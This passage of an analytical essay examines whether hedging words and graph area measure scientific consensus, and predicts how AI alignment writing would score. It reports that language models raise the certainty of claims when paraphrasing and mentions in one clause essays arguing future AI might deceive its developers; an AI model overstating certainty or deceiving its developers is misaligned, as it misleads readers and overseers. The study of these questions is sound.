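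A change in style would not explain why the fall was steepest soon after publication. To separate the effect of a cited paper's age from that of the citing article's date, one could compare how authors cite new and old papers in articles published in 2017. These authors would all be writing under the same conventions, so any difference would have to come from the cited papers or from how authors use them.

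### Authors' first languages

Two chemists who work on the same reaction have the same evidence and the same colleagues, whatever their native languages. If they hedge differently in English, the difference probably comes from training. *Some linguistic and pragmatic considerations affecting science reporting in English* describes manuscripts by non-native speakers as more assertive than those by native speakers, and attributes this to an incomplete command of English modal verbs. A writer who knows only "may" and "can" has fewer ways to be cautious than one who also knows "would seem to".

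Hedging also differs between academic traditions. Thelwall cites comparisons in which authors hedged more in English than in Spanish or Malay, and more in German than in Chinese. In *Hedging use in Spanish academic writing*, Yao and Sun attribute variation in hedging to cultural influences and to writers' proficiency in a second language.

The size of the effect is uncertain. One comparison found that native English speakers hedged more than native Vietnamese speakers in journal articles, but another, in applied linguistics, found that the two groups hedged about equally. Turkish and native English authors in language teaching differed little overall, although they preferred different hedges.

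Comparisons based on published rates are even less reliable. Indonesian researchers used about 10.4 hedges per 1,000 words in 400 English-language articles from the social sciences, law and humanities, while Hyland and Jiang found 14.9 in sociology articles from 2015. The Indonesian figure includes "can", which made up 31 per cent of the hedges and which some researchers would not count. Without it the rate would be 7.2. The articles also came from Indonesian journals, whose editors may have had different expectations.

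Even a modest effect could change a field's hedge rate as the field becomes more international. Suppose native speakers hedge 15 times per 1,000 words and other authors 11 times. If the proportion of other authors rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the field's rate falls from 14.2 to 12.6, even though no individual writes differently and no dispute has ended.

### Hedges lost in paraphrase

Horn (2001), cited in Chen, Song and Heo's *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (2017), found that scientists often leave out the original hedges when they paraphrase claims from the literature. A paraphrase is a good test of convention because the claim and the evidence behind it stay the same, so the reason for a dropped hedge must lie with the person paraphrasing.

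Writers who leave out a hedge when citing a paper aren't necessarily being careless. Chen and colleagues note that a citation is itself a kind of hedge, since it passes responsibility to the cited author. "X causes Y (Jones 2015)" may mean only that Jones claimed it. A reader who knows this custom won't be misled, but a count of hedging words will treat the claim as unhedged, and a newcomer to the field may read it that way too.

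Losses can build up if authors copy one another without reading the original. Suppose that each restatement keeps a hedge with a probability of 0.8 and that nobody puts a lost hedge back. The share of restatements that still have the hedge after k steps is

share = 0.8^k

or 33 per cent after five steps. Someone who read the literature in order would see a tentative claim turn into an accepted fact, even if nobody had tested it again.

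Copying sentences from earlier citing papers could also produce Small's results without any growth in consensus. Older and more cited papers have more earlier citations to copy, so more of the sentences citing them may be copies of copies. Copying would not explain the paper on cancer stem cells, because it removes hedges and does not add them. Small's team could test the idea by separating authors who had repeated an experiment from those who only mentioned it. If hedges disappeared equally fast in both groups, real acceptance would be the better explanation.

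It is less clear whether journalists add or remove hedges when they restate a scientific claim. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012), in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, describe a small 1986 study by Fahnestock that found that popular accounts removed hedges from scientific observations. In their own sample, by contrast, they judged 28 per cent of 78 newspaper sentences about genetically modified food to be uncertain, against 20 per cent of 75 sentences from scientific abstracts. The difference is only 1.2 standard errors, so it is weak evidence for either view. In a much larger set of 6,586 findings, news reports again expressed less certainty than the abstracts.

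Newspapers may hedge more because journalists quote critics or use vague phrases such as "some experts", which many annotators count as uncertain. Abstracts are also a poor baseline, since authors in some fields state their main result more strongly there than in the discussion. A news report could therefore be more cautious than the abstract and still bolder than the article as a whole.

### What AI writing tools do to the counts

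Language models now produce many paraphrases, and researchers can run them repeatedly on the same sentence. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models 397 one-sentence scientific findings and asked for either a paraphrase or a version for *The New York Times*. They also used 800 sentences from radiology reports. A sixth model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, to reduce the effect of which sentence came first.

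Depending on the model, 37.5 to 64 per cent of the scientific paraphrases and 44 to 75 per cent of the newspaper versions differed from the original in certainty. Three of the five models raised the certainty of scientific findings 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while the other two did both about equally often. When the models rewrote or summarised whole academic abstracts, all five raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. This result is more tentative because the researchers had not checked the method for abstracts against human judgements.

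In a test on single sentences with 129 people, the judging model's ratings had a correlation of .47 with the average human judgement, compared with .34 for a typical person. But people agreed only weakly with one another, so readers might not notice many of the smaller changes.

With repeated paraphrasing, most of the change in the scientific findings came with the first paraphrase, but in the radiology sentences it kept building up. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. These sentences had about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific findings, so the models may have had more hedges to drop.

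Belem and colleagues also tested whether the models strengthened claims they treated as true. They found almost no relation between a model's stated view of a claim and how it changed the claim's certainty. The models may instead have learned the habits of different genres, such as the confident verbs of science journalism, or training may have rewarded them for sounding decisive, but the experiment does not show which.

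It also doesn't show how far published articles have changed. Authors often use such tools for small corrections, and they can restore a hedge before submitting. The evidence from published text mostly concerns words other than hedges. Times Higher Education's *AI’s hyperbole ‘making journal abstracts harder to read’* (2025) reports that researchers at two Chinese universities analysed more than 820,000 preprint abstracts and found that grandiose words such as "unprecedented" and "exceptional" had become more common since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Such words praise the work, and an author can call a result exceptional while hedging its explanation.

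The declines that Yao and colleagues and Yang and Guo found cannot be due to ChatGPT, because their samples end in 2021 and 2020, before its release. A future survey that extends either series will have to account for AI writing tools, which authors may use more in some fields than in others. If rewriting with AI removed a fifth of the hedges in an article, and 80 per cent of authors in hard fields used it but only 20 per cent in soft fields, Hyland's rates would fall from 10.5 to 8.8 hedges per 1,000 words in hard fields and from 17.8 to 17.1 in soft fields. The ratio between them would rise from 1.7 to 1.9, making the hard fields look more united than before.

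Careful instructions to the model would reduce this effect. When Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the original meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty, increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced, but about 40 per cent of the sentences still changed. A field's average might then stay about right while many individual claims became too strong or too weak.

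### Conventions that began as agreement

Hedging could reflect both agreement and convention if the convention began as a response to agreement. Physicists may have begun to write plainly because they agreed on so much. Their students could then keep the style even on problems where physicists disagreed, because a paper full of "perhaps" would look amateurish to a referee. Students may likewise keep a specialty's habit of drawing graphs.

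A confident writing style can also spread to fields that never had the agreement behind it. *Socio-environmental modeling shows physics-like confidence with water modeling surpassing it in numerical claims* (2025) compares hedges and boosters in knowledge claims across fields. Researchers who model how people and their environment affect each other expressed about as much confidence as physicists. The modelers' subject is far more complex, and they may have adopted the style of physics along with its equations. The result depends on the word list, which counts "important" and "advancement" as boosters although neither expresses certainty about a claim.

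The IPCC's rule shows that a convention can also make wording follow agreement. Other fields may have unwritten rules of the same kind, such as hedging whatever a referee might dispute. The hedge rate would then depend on both the convention and the amount of dispute. As a simple model,

hedge rate = c + k × d

where d is the share of claims in dispute, c is the rate of hedging that authors do from politeness or habit, and k is how much they add for disputed claims. If one field has c = 8, k = 10 and d = 0.2, its rate is 10. If another has c = 4, k = 10 and d = 0.5, its rate is 9. The second field has much more dispute and still hedges less. But within either field, hedging will fall as authors settle disputes, provided that c and k stay the same.

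On this model, hedging is better evidence of change within a field than of differences between fields. Even change within a field is hard to interpret over several decades, because c and k probably don't stay the same that long.

### A decisive test

A decisive test would follow one claim from dispute to settlement, with surveys every few years to measure how many specialists accepted it. Coders would read the same section of research articles throughout, preferably from the same journals, without knowing when each article was published. They would find every sentence that stated the claim and record whether the author had hedged it.

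The researchers would also have to allow for the general decline in hedging. They could estimate it by counting hedges on other claims in the same articles, choosing claims on which agreement had not changed. Suppose that authors hedge 40 per cent of sentences about the main claim before the dispute is settled and 15 per cent afterwards, while the figure for the other claims falls from 30 to 22 per cent. The general decline would account for 8 points of the 25-point fall, and growing agreement could explain the other 17.

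The consensus reading would gain support if those 17 points appeared only after the surveys showed more agreement. If the hedges disappeared first, authors might have lost them while paraphrasing, and readers who took the claim as settled might then have come to agree with it. The convention reading predicts that hedging will fall for the main claim and the other claims together.

Claims that lose support would be an even better test. In these studies, changing fashion, careless paraphrase and AI tools have mostly reduced hedging, so they would not easily explain why authors started to hedge a particular claim again. The paper on cancer stem cells is one such case, but a proper test would need many, along with surveys of what specialists believed at the time.

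## Whether the two markers agree with each other and with direct measures of consensus

If graph area and hedging both measure consensus, fields that devote more space to graphs should hedge less. The rankings of fields by each marker should also match measures of agreement that don't depend on how authors write or lay out their papers.

The two markers need not rank fields in exactly the same order, even if both track consensus. Suppose each has a correlation of .7 with consensus, ignoring the sign, and otherwise depends on unrelated things. The correlation between the markers would then be only .7 × .7 = .49. A close match would not prove much either, because a complex subject could by itself make authors print fewer graphs and hedge more. The most useful fields for testing the markers are those where they indicate opposite levels of consensus, because at least one marker must be wrong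 there.

### The disciplines with both figures

Physics, biology and sociology appear both in Hyland's corpus and among the seven disciplines whose graph area Smith and colleagues compared. Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra's hedge count adds chemistry and mathematics. They used a different word list, so the rates in their count can be compared with one another but not with Hyland's. The table gives graph area only as high or low because Smith and colleagues used about four journals per discipline, too few for a finer ranking.

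| Discipline | Graph area | Hedges per 1,000 words, Hyland | Hedges per 1,000 words, Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | High | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Chemistry | High | – | 6.2 |
| Biology | High | 13.6 | – |
| Mathematics | Low | – | 9.2 |
| Sociology | Low | 14.7 | – |

In Hyland's column, physicists hedge least and sociologists most, as their graph areas would suggest. But two unrelated measures would rank three fields in the same order one time in six. In the other column, chemistry fits the expected pattern, but physicists hedge slightly more than mathematicians despite printing many more graphs.

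Neither hedge count covers economics or medicine, both of which the graph comparison includes. Hu and Cao found 9.1 hedges per 1,000 words in psychology, but they coded only the text after the methods section. Comparing that figure with Hyland's would make psychologists look less cautious than physicists.

### Mathematics

Proofs settle most disputes in mathematics, so the field should rank near the top on a measure of consensus, but it falls near the bottom by graph area, alongside the social sciences, because proofs contain no data to plot.

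Hedging gives a better answer than graphs do, though the result varies between studies. Using a language model, Thelwall found hedges in fewer articles in a mathematics journal than in most other journals, and the model's ratings of claim strength were highest in the formal sciences. In Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra's study, mathematicians hedged more than chemists and even historians, though words such as "suppose" may have inflated the mathematicians' rate.

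Even if mathematicians hedge little, consensus may not be the reason. Mathematicians write "we prove that" before any colleague has checked the proof, and the wording is just as certain when the proof contains a mistake. The plain wording reflects the kind of evidence a proof provides, and agreement comes later, when other mathematicians have read the proof.

Including mathematics could greatly weaken the correlation between graph area and rated hardness. Suppose judges rated it 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the seven disciplines, and its graph area were 1.2 standard deviations below theirs. With both quantities in standard deviations, the correlation across eight disciplines would be

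r = (7 × .97 − ⅞ × 1.2²) ÷ (7 + ⅞ × 1.2²) = 5.53 ÷ 8.26 = .67

instead of .97. It would no longer be statistically significant, since eight points need a correlation of about .71.

Researchers who test the hierarchy of the sciences often leave mathematics out or treat it separately. *Origins of Genius*, a set of lecture slides by Simonton, omits mathematics because it has no empirical subject matter. Fanelli and Glänzel added mathematics and the humanities only in a secondary test, arguing that physical facts constrain neither. Adding the two weakened several of their predictors. For example, the coefficient for the number of authors shrank from −0.43 to −0.09, and the one for relative title length changed sign. These changes may come from the humanities as much as from mathematics.

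Leaving mathematics out is reasonable for graph area, since data graphs require data. But the same reasoning applies to theoretical work in physics or economics, so graph area could be a sign of consensus only among fields that work mainly with data.

### Biology

Fanelli and Glänzel used biology to test whether the sciences form a gradual hierarchy or simply split into natural and social sciences. Biology should fall between physics and sociology if the hierarchy is gradual, and look like physics if there is only a split. It fell between them on most of their measures.

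Biology is close to physics in graph area, with graphs taking up about one-sixth of the page, but much closer to sociology in hedging. Hyland's hedging figures are 9.6 for physics, 13.6 for biology and 14.7 for sociology, which places biology 78 per cent of the way from physics to sociology.

The difference in hedging between biology and physics is probably real. If articles vary about as much as Hu and Cao's did, with a standard deviation of 4.5, the difference between two averages of 30 articles has a standard error of about 1.2. Biologists used 4.0 more hedges per 1,000 words than physicists, a difference of over three standard errors. They used only 1.1 fewer than sociologists, which could easily be chance.

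Hyland's biology articles all came from molecular biology, which Fanelli and Glänzel place at the hard end of the discipline, so softer specialties such as ecology can't explain the result. His physics articles came from magnetic physics and may not represent physics as a whole. The data on graphs also come from different journals than Hyland's articles. Biomedical papers contain many photographs, and molecular biologists may use fewer graphs than other biologists. Measuring both markers in the same articles would avoid this problem.

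The two markers may also give different results because authors use graphs and hedges for different parts of an argument. One of Hyland's examples is a biologist writing that a model "implies" a function for grana, the stacks of membranes inside chloroplasts. A biologist can plot how much light the membranes absorb but has to infer what they are for, so a paper like this could contain many graphs and many hedges. The reasons Hyland gives for hedging in the sciences include preliminary results, small samples and doubtful evidence, which can make an author cautious even when nobody disagrees.

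Hedging may also depend on convention, since it is a choice of wording, like the use of "we" and "our". Fanelli and Glänzel expected the use of these pronouns to depend heavily on convention, and found that it made the biological sciences look more like the social sciences than any of their hypotheses predicted.

### Simonton's five disciplines

Simonton's composite combined seven indicators, which were graph prominence, agreement in peer evaluation, the ratio of theories to laws, how often researchers consult colleagues, how fast the literature becomes obsolete, how often researchers make an impact early in their careers, and how concentrated citations are. The composite ranked physics first, followed by chemistry, biology, psychology and sociology. Psychology's score was much closer to biology's than to sociology's. Hedging was not among the seven indicators or the five others he used to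 check them.

*Origins of Genius* reports correlations of .64 to .99 between such indicators and the hierarchy. The median, .92, is the correlation for agreement in peer evaluation. Most of the indicators put the disciplines in exactly the same order.

A correlation of .92 across only five disciplines is very imprecise. Fisher's transformation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about .20 to .99. With five disciplines, a correlation has to reach .88 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the lowest one, .64 for how often other researchers anticipate a scientist's work, could well be due to chance.

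Many things that have nothing to do with agreement also differ between the natural and social sciences. Suppose someone scored each discipline by whether its departments usually keep cylinders of compressed gas, giving physics, chemistry and biology 1 and psychology and sociology 0. If physics has rank 5 and sociology rank 1, the correlation between these scores and the ranks is

r = 3 ÷ √(10 × 1.2) = .87

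which is almost as high as the figure for peer evaluation. Any measure that separates the natural from the social sciences will do well in such a comparison, and it will also correlate strongly with other measures that separate them.

Trying many measures makes it more likely that one will match the expected ranking by chance. Five disciplines can be ranked in 120 ways, so an unrelated measure has a 1 in 60 chance of producing the expected order or its exact reverse. Fanelli and Glänzel noticed that the literature contains remarkably few null results and suspected publication bias. A researcher whose new marker put chemistry below psychology might not publish the result.

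The remedy is to include more fields, with enough natural sciences and enough social sciences to compare fields within each group. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of .5 requires about 29 fields.

A measure that separates the natural sciences from the social sciences may not reproduce the usual order of hardness within each group. Evans and colleagues measured how fast the vocabulary of eight disciplines changed from one three-year period to the next, as a sign of rapid discovery. As they expected, it changed faster in the natural sciences than in the social sciences. But it also changed faster in chemistry and biology than in physics, and faster in sociology and political science than in economics and psychology.

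### "Uh" and "um" in lectures

One of Simonton's additional indicators was how often lecturers say "uh" or "um", which is perhaps the nearest spoken equivalent of hedging. It comes from a 1991 paper by Stanley Schachter, Nicholas Christenfeld and their colleagues, who sent trained coders to lectures in ten disciplines to count these pauses. According to a 1992 press release from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), natural scientists averaged 1.39 a minute, social scientists 3.84 and humanists 4.85.

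The psychologists had predicted this order because they assumed that speakers say "uh" while choosing their next words, so a subject that offers more ways to continue a sentence should produce more pauses. A physicist who has started to say E = mc² can finish in only one way, while a critic explaining what Shakespeare probably meant in a passage of *King Lear* has many options. Teaching aids, preparation time and the lecturers' age, sex and experience did not explain the differences. Neither did the lecturers' general way of speaking, since the differences vanished when the lecturers talked about teaching.

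Biologists and mathematicians were among the lecturers who paused least. The result for mathematicians fits the low hedging that Thelwall's model showed in their field, but the result for biologists is the opposite of Hyland's, in which molecular biologists hedged nearly as much as sociologists. Cole's distinction between a discipline's core and its frontier could explain the difference, because lectures mostly cover the core and research articles the frontier. If so, pauses in lectures may be a better guide to what a field has settled, and hedges in articles to what its researchers are still working out.

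Lecturers may pause to choose between synonyms, even when everyone in their field accepts the same theory. "Molecule" has no synonym, for example, but "affection" has several. *The Vocabularies of Academia*, a follow-up study, found that scientists used fewer different words than humanists in both their lectures and their publications. A field could therefore have a low rate of pauses because its members share a technical vocabulary, which shows that they agree on terms but not necessarily on theories.

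### Reviewer agreement, surveys and shared references

Agreement between reviewers is the most direct measure of consensus available for several of these disciplines, since it compares reviewers' judgments rather than applicants' writing style. The evidence on whether disciplines differ in reviewer agreement seems contradictory. Cole found that disciplines differ little at the research frontier, based partly on reviews of applications to the National Science Foundation. But in Simonton's analysis, agreement in peer evaluation correlates .92 with disciplines' rank in the hierarchy. Simonton cites Cole's paper, so the two may share some data.

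Both could be right, because a correlation measures how consistently two things vary together, not how large the differences are. Suppose that reviewer agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, is .34 in physics, .33 in chemistry, .32 in biology, .31 in psychology and .30 in sociology, and that graph area falls in equal steps from .17 to .05 in the same order. The correlation is 1, even though reviewers in physics agree only slightly more than reviewers in sociology. Graph area would rank the disciplines perfectly but greatly exaggerate how much they differ in reviewer agreement.

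Surveys of researchers could measure agreement without involving referees, but most available surveys measure something else. Lodahl and Gordon's survey, for example, mostly recorded each field's reputation for agreement.

A survey by Prpić in 2008, which *Origins of Genius* summarises, comes closer because it allows a comparison of researchers' own answers. She asked 310 natural scientists and 167 social scientists about objectivity in science. Among the natural scientists, 76.2 per cent thought it attainable and attained, 20.4 per cent doubted that it could be complete, and 3.4 per cent thought it impossible or non-existent. The social scientists' figures were 52.5, 30.3 and 17.2 per cent. The chance that two randomly chosen researchers give the same answer is the sum of the squared shares:

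natural scientists: .762² + .204² + .034² = .62
social scientists: .525² + .303² + .172² = .40

Natural scientists agreed more, as the hierarchy predicts. But the comparison used only one philosophical question, and two broad groups are too few to show whether either marker ranks individual disciplines correctly.

Fanelli and Glänzel used shared references, which depend less on wording. They looked for pairs of papers that cited the same sources and were published at almost the same time, so that neither could have inspired the other. Papers in the physical sciences tended to share many references with a few others, as one would expect if researchers cluster around well-defined problems. Papers in the social sciences tended to share fewer references with more papers. However, psychology and psychiatry together looked less coherent than economics and business, although people usually consider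 psychology the harder field.

Evans and colleagues also proposed a measure of consensus that uses neither graphs nor hedges. It depends on how far a discipline concentrates on a few words:

consensus = 1 − entropy ÷ maximum possible entropy

The score is 0 when authors use every word equally often, which is when entropy is highest, and it rises as word use becomes less equal. With a vocabulary of four words, for example, the score is .32 if one word makes up 70 per cent of the text and the others 10 per cent each. Ranking the eight disciplines by this score gave roughly their usual order and placed mathematics among the natural sciences, which graph area does not.

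Sample size may explain part of this result. A larger sample of the same literature contains more rare words, which raise the maximum entropy more than the actual entropy, so the consensus score rises. Evans and colleagues used about 5.1 million words from physics and 260,000 from sociology. Their samples, from largest to smallest, were physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics, economics, psychology, sociology and political science, which is close to the order of the consensus scores. They got similar results with broader samples, but these would not remove the problem unless they were equal in size.

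Simonton's composite comes closest to comparing graph area with a direct measure of agreement, but it covers only five disciplines. Hyland, Hu and Cao, and Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra counted hedges but did not measure reviewer agreement or survey specialists about what they believe. A funding agency could test both markers on the same researchers by comparing how far its reviewers agree in each specialty with the graph area and frequency of hedging in those reviewers' own articles.

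## How writing on AI alignment would score

A search found no published measurements of graph area or hedging in alignment writing, though some may exist. For now, any score for the field is a prediction. The best starting points for that prediction are measurements of machine-learning papers, which experimental alignment papers closely resemble, and several analyses of the alignment literature by topic.

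### How boldly machine-learning papers make their claims

Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) made the closest measurement in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*. They scored the abstracts of 8,485 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They tried to hold the results constant, since an abstract may sound bold because its results are strong or because its authors like bold language.

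1. A language model extracted the methods and results from each paper and left out the authors' framing.
2. A language model wrote 30 new abstracts from this material, each in the style of a different character, such as an overly cautious statistician.
3. Another model compared the real abstract with each of the 30 and chose the one that made the stronger claim.
4. A statistical model turned the wins and losses into a score.

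The last step assumes that abstract A beats abstract B with probability

P(A beats B) = e^(a − b) ÷ (1 + e^(a − b))

where a and b are their scores. An abstract one point above another would win 73 per cent of the time. When people made some of the same comparisons, their majority vote agreed with the model in 88 per cent of them.

Abstracts were boldest in applied areas such as computer vision and most cautious in theoretical areas. Papers on fairness, safety, privacy and interpretability came in between, but Qiu and colleagues scored these 589 papers as one group, so they give no separate figure for alignment. Scores also rose sharply after 2023, which they attribute mostly to AI writing tools, so a comparison between fields has to use papers from the same years.

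The caution of theorists does not necessarily conflict with Thelwall's model, in which claims were strongest in the formal sciences, because the two studies measured different things. The ICLR score rises when authors stress how new, general or important their work is, so a theorist who is certain of a theorem but modest about its importance can still score low.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether a paper's rhetorical score predicted how much its reviewers' ratings differed, a direct measure of agreement. It did not, and it had almost no relation to the average rating either. This is a reason not to judge from an abstract's tone how much experts would disagree about the paper. It doesn't settle whether hedges follow consensus, because boldness is not the opposite of hedging.

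James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, measured overstatement, which is how far a claim's wording exceeds the evidence in the same paper. They used language models to give a score from 0 to 1 to each of 10,641 claims from 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. A hedged claim with no evidence could score much higher than a blunt claim with good evidence, which scores 0. On a sample of 30 claims, agreement between the models and two human evaluators was .62, where 1 is perfect. The study kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score, so its data can't show whether authors overstate more when experts disagree.

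There is less evidence on graphs. *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information* (2019) tracked two types of figure in four areas of computer science, including artificial intelligence and machine learning. One type, the neural network diagram, is not a data graph. The study also counted papers instead of measuring page area.

### What researchers have counted in the alignment literature

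Text analyses of alignment writing have mostly sorted it by topic. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) analysed 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated website where researchers share ideas informally, and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. A program grouped them into five clusters by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. Work on theoretical foundations, human values and governance appeared mostly on the forum, and applied work mostly on arXiv. A sample taken from only one of the sites at that time would therefore have been mostly theory or mostly experiments.

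Later analyses cover more papers but don't measure these markers. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) divided 497 alignment papers into 206 technical ones and 291 that also deal with people and institutions. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) sorted papers by type and found that most presented new methods or proposed how to think about the problem.

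*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics, a neighbouring field that focuses more on present harms such as injustice. A language model judged how far each paper engaged with the other field and classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged. Authors who ignore a rival school have no need to soften their claims for its members, so a low hedge rate could come from two groups not reading each other, even if they would disagree strongly if they did.

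### Predictions for four kinds of text

The predictions in the table rest on the findings for other fields, and nobody seems to have tested them.

| Kind of text | Predicted graph share | Predicted hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental papers | High, perhaps .10 to .15 | Moderate, mostly where authors interpret results |
| Formal theory | Close to zero | Low in proofs, higher where authors apply them |
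| Conceptual essays and forum posts | Close to zero, unless they report experiments | High, with many boosters |
| Developers' system cards | Moderate | Uneven, with large differences between companies |

Experiments on language models produce data that are easy to plot. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to correct a fault in a model's behaviour. They trained the model with one method after another and posted the results on a leaderboard. The resulting series of scores over time suits a line graph. The prediction could still be too high, because machine-learning researchers also like to report benchmark scores in large tables.

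Researchers who run alignment experiments can state a test score flatly, but they have to be more careful about why a method worked and whether it would work on a more capable model. The quantitative social scientists in Hu and Cao's study hedged their causal explanations for a similar reason. Experimental alignment papers may therefore contain more hedges than other machine-learning papers, where researchers can often just report the result.

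A formal alignment paper typically defines an idealised agent and proves how it would behave under stated assumptions. As in mathematics, the proofs involve no data to plot and give little reason to hedge. But whether a real AI system satisfies the assumptions is an empirical question, so hedges should cluster in the introduction and discussion. Counting hedges only in the proofs would make researchers in the field look much more certain than they are.

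Conceptual essays resemble philosophy, which had the second-highest rate of hedges and the highest rate of boosters in Hyland's corpus. An author who argues that future AI systems might deceive their developers has little to measure yet and many possible objections to answer. Forum posts are more varied. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists both "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability" and a progress update on negative experimental results among Google DeepMind's recent output. A post like the progress update could have as many graphs as a conference paper, so a fair survey would sort posts by content rather than by website.

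A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's capabilities, testing and safeguards. Comparisons with earlier models suit bar charts, but the pages on policy and procedure have nothing to plot. The wording is harder to predict because developers have to reassure customers and regulators as well as inform researchers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) notes that developers often go beyond reporting a score and claim that a model is safe enough, while withholding much of what outsiders would need to check that claim. A company could therefore write confidently about something other researchers can't confirm or dispute.

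Model cards, which are usually shorter documents of the same kind, show some evidence of company style. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the use of safety vocabulary depended more on who developed the model than on the model's popularity or technical characteristics. Many cards contained general disclaimers, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing any testing for it. The "may" protects the company but gives the reader almost no information about how likely the harm is.

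Hedge counts are even less suitable for safety frameworks, the policies in which developers promise to test for dangerous capabilities and say what they will do if they find them. In these policies, "may" gives the company permission. If a developer changed "we will test every model" to "we may test every model", a hedge count would show more doubt, although the company had only given itself more freedom. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these policies, ranking the strength of each from "must" down to "may". Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, so a hedge count could be badly wrong.

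### Epistemic status and stated probabilities

Forum authors often state their uncertainty once, in a note headed "epistemic status" at the top of the post. *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people interested in AI safety also post, quotes a definition of the term. By that definition, the note describes how confident the author is, how much reputation they would stake on the post, and what tests its thesis has passed. Some notes include details that hedging words can't convey, such as the fact that the author spent only about five hours on the work.

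One example in *Epistemic status* shows the problem with counting hedges. Its author writes, "I removed most weasel words for clarity, but that doesn't mean I'm very confident." Suppose a 2,000-word post had 20 hedges, or 10 per 1,000 words. If the author deleted them all and put "I'm uncertain about all of this" at the top, the rate would fall to 0.5. The author would be just as unsure as before, and readers might understand that uncertainty better.

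Hedge counts are an incomplete guide to certainty in ordinary scientific writing too. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) compared the number of hedges in sentences with ratings of how certain the sentences sounded. The correlation had a magnitude of .55, so hedge counts accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The correlation would probably be weaker for forum posts in which writers put all their doubts in an opening note.

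Alignment authors also give numerical probabilities. Before a 2026 meeting on existential risk, 59 of those due to attend estimated the probability that humanity would become extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median answer was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. An author who writes "I put this at 25 per cent" expresses a lot of uncertainty without using a hedge, while "I put this at 99 per cent" has the same form but works more like a booster.

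A survey of alignment writing should therefore record epistemic status notes and probabilities separately from hedges. Probabilities let a reader compare authors directly. If ten authors all put an event at about 25 per cent, they agree but are quite unsure that it will happen. If five say 2 per cent and five say 90, each may be fairly confident, but they disagree. Hedge rates can't distinguish shared uncertainty from disagreement. The organiser of the 2026 survey, commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, had the impression that leaders in the field hold a wide range of views.

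### How the choice of texts changes the score

The field's overall score depends heavily on which texts are sampled. In an invented example, experimental papers have a graph share of .15 and conceptual essays have a share of .02.

30% of pages from papers: 0.3 × .15 + 0.7 × .02 = .059
70% of pages from papers: 0.7 × .15 + 0.3 × .02 = .111

The second sample would make alignment look nearly twice as graphical as the first, though both come from the same body of writing. The hedging rate would change as well. If papers had 9 hedges per 1,000 words and essays had 17, a sample with 30 per cent of its words from papers would have a rate of 14.6, about the same as sociology in Hyland's corpus. With 70 per cent from papers, the rate would be 11.4, lower than biology's.

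Existing collections contain different kinds of text, which could distort comparisons between their scores. About three-quarters of the texts that Kirchner and colleagues analysed in 2022 were forum posts, while the safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected were peer-reviewed articles and preprints. Anyone who scored the first collection and then the second might conclude that alignment had become a harder science in a few years. Some of the change could be real, since experimental work may well have grown. To find out, one would have to score each kind of text separately, or combine the scores in the same proportions every year.

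Longer texts also count for more in the total, as they do within a journal. If each of the 707 papers in the 2022 collection were as long as one of the 2,138 posts, the total would be .052 with the invented graph shares. If the papers were three times as long, they would fill half the pages, and the total would be .085.

Forum posts are also hard to measure because they have no pages. The text around a graph gets longer or shorter with the size of the window, so the graph's share of the space can change. One solution would be to print every post in the same format before measuring it.

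### Counting hedges and boosters in two abstracts

Two abstracts from 2026 can illustrate how such a count works. Zhu's abstract reports measurements of safety frameworks and serves as the experimental example, although Zhu analysed documents and did not run an experiment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's abstract is mainly conceptual and sets out ways for two fields to deal with their differences, but it also reports some data. Each hyphenated word or number counts as one word.

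| | Zhu | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 329 | 271 |
| Hedges | 1 ("argue") | 3 ("roughly", "primarily", "claim") |
| Boosters | 0 | 2 ("find", twice) |
| Hedges per 1,000 words | 3.0 | 11.1 |
| Boosters per 1,000 words | 0 | 7.4 |

"Argue" and "claim" count as hedges because they present a statement as a position rather than a fact. "Roughly" and "primarily" count because they limit how exactly a statement applies. "Find" counts as a booster because it presents a result as established. A stricter coder might leave it out, and then neither abstract would contain a booster.

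Some other words look like hedges but aren't used that way here. Zhu writes that publication duties "should" include a list of changes, which is a recommendation. In the other abstract, "possible" describes ways the fields could engage with each other. Zhu also states uncertainty clearly without a hedge, writing that the data "cannot separate" a difference from chance.

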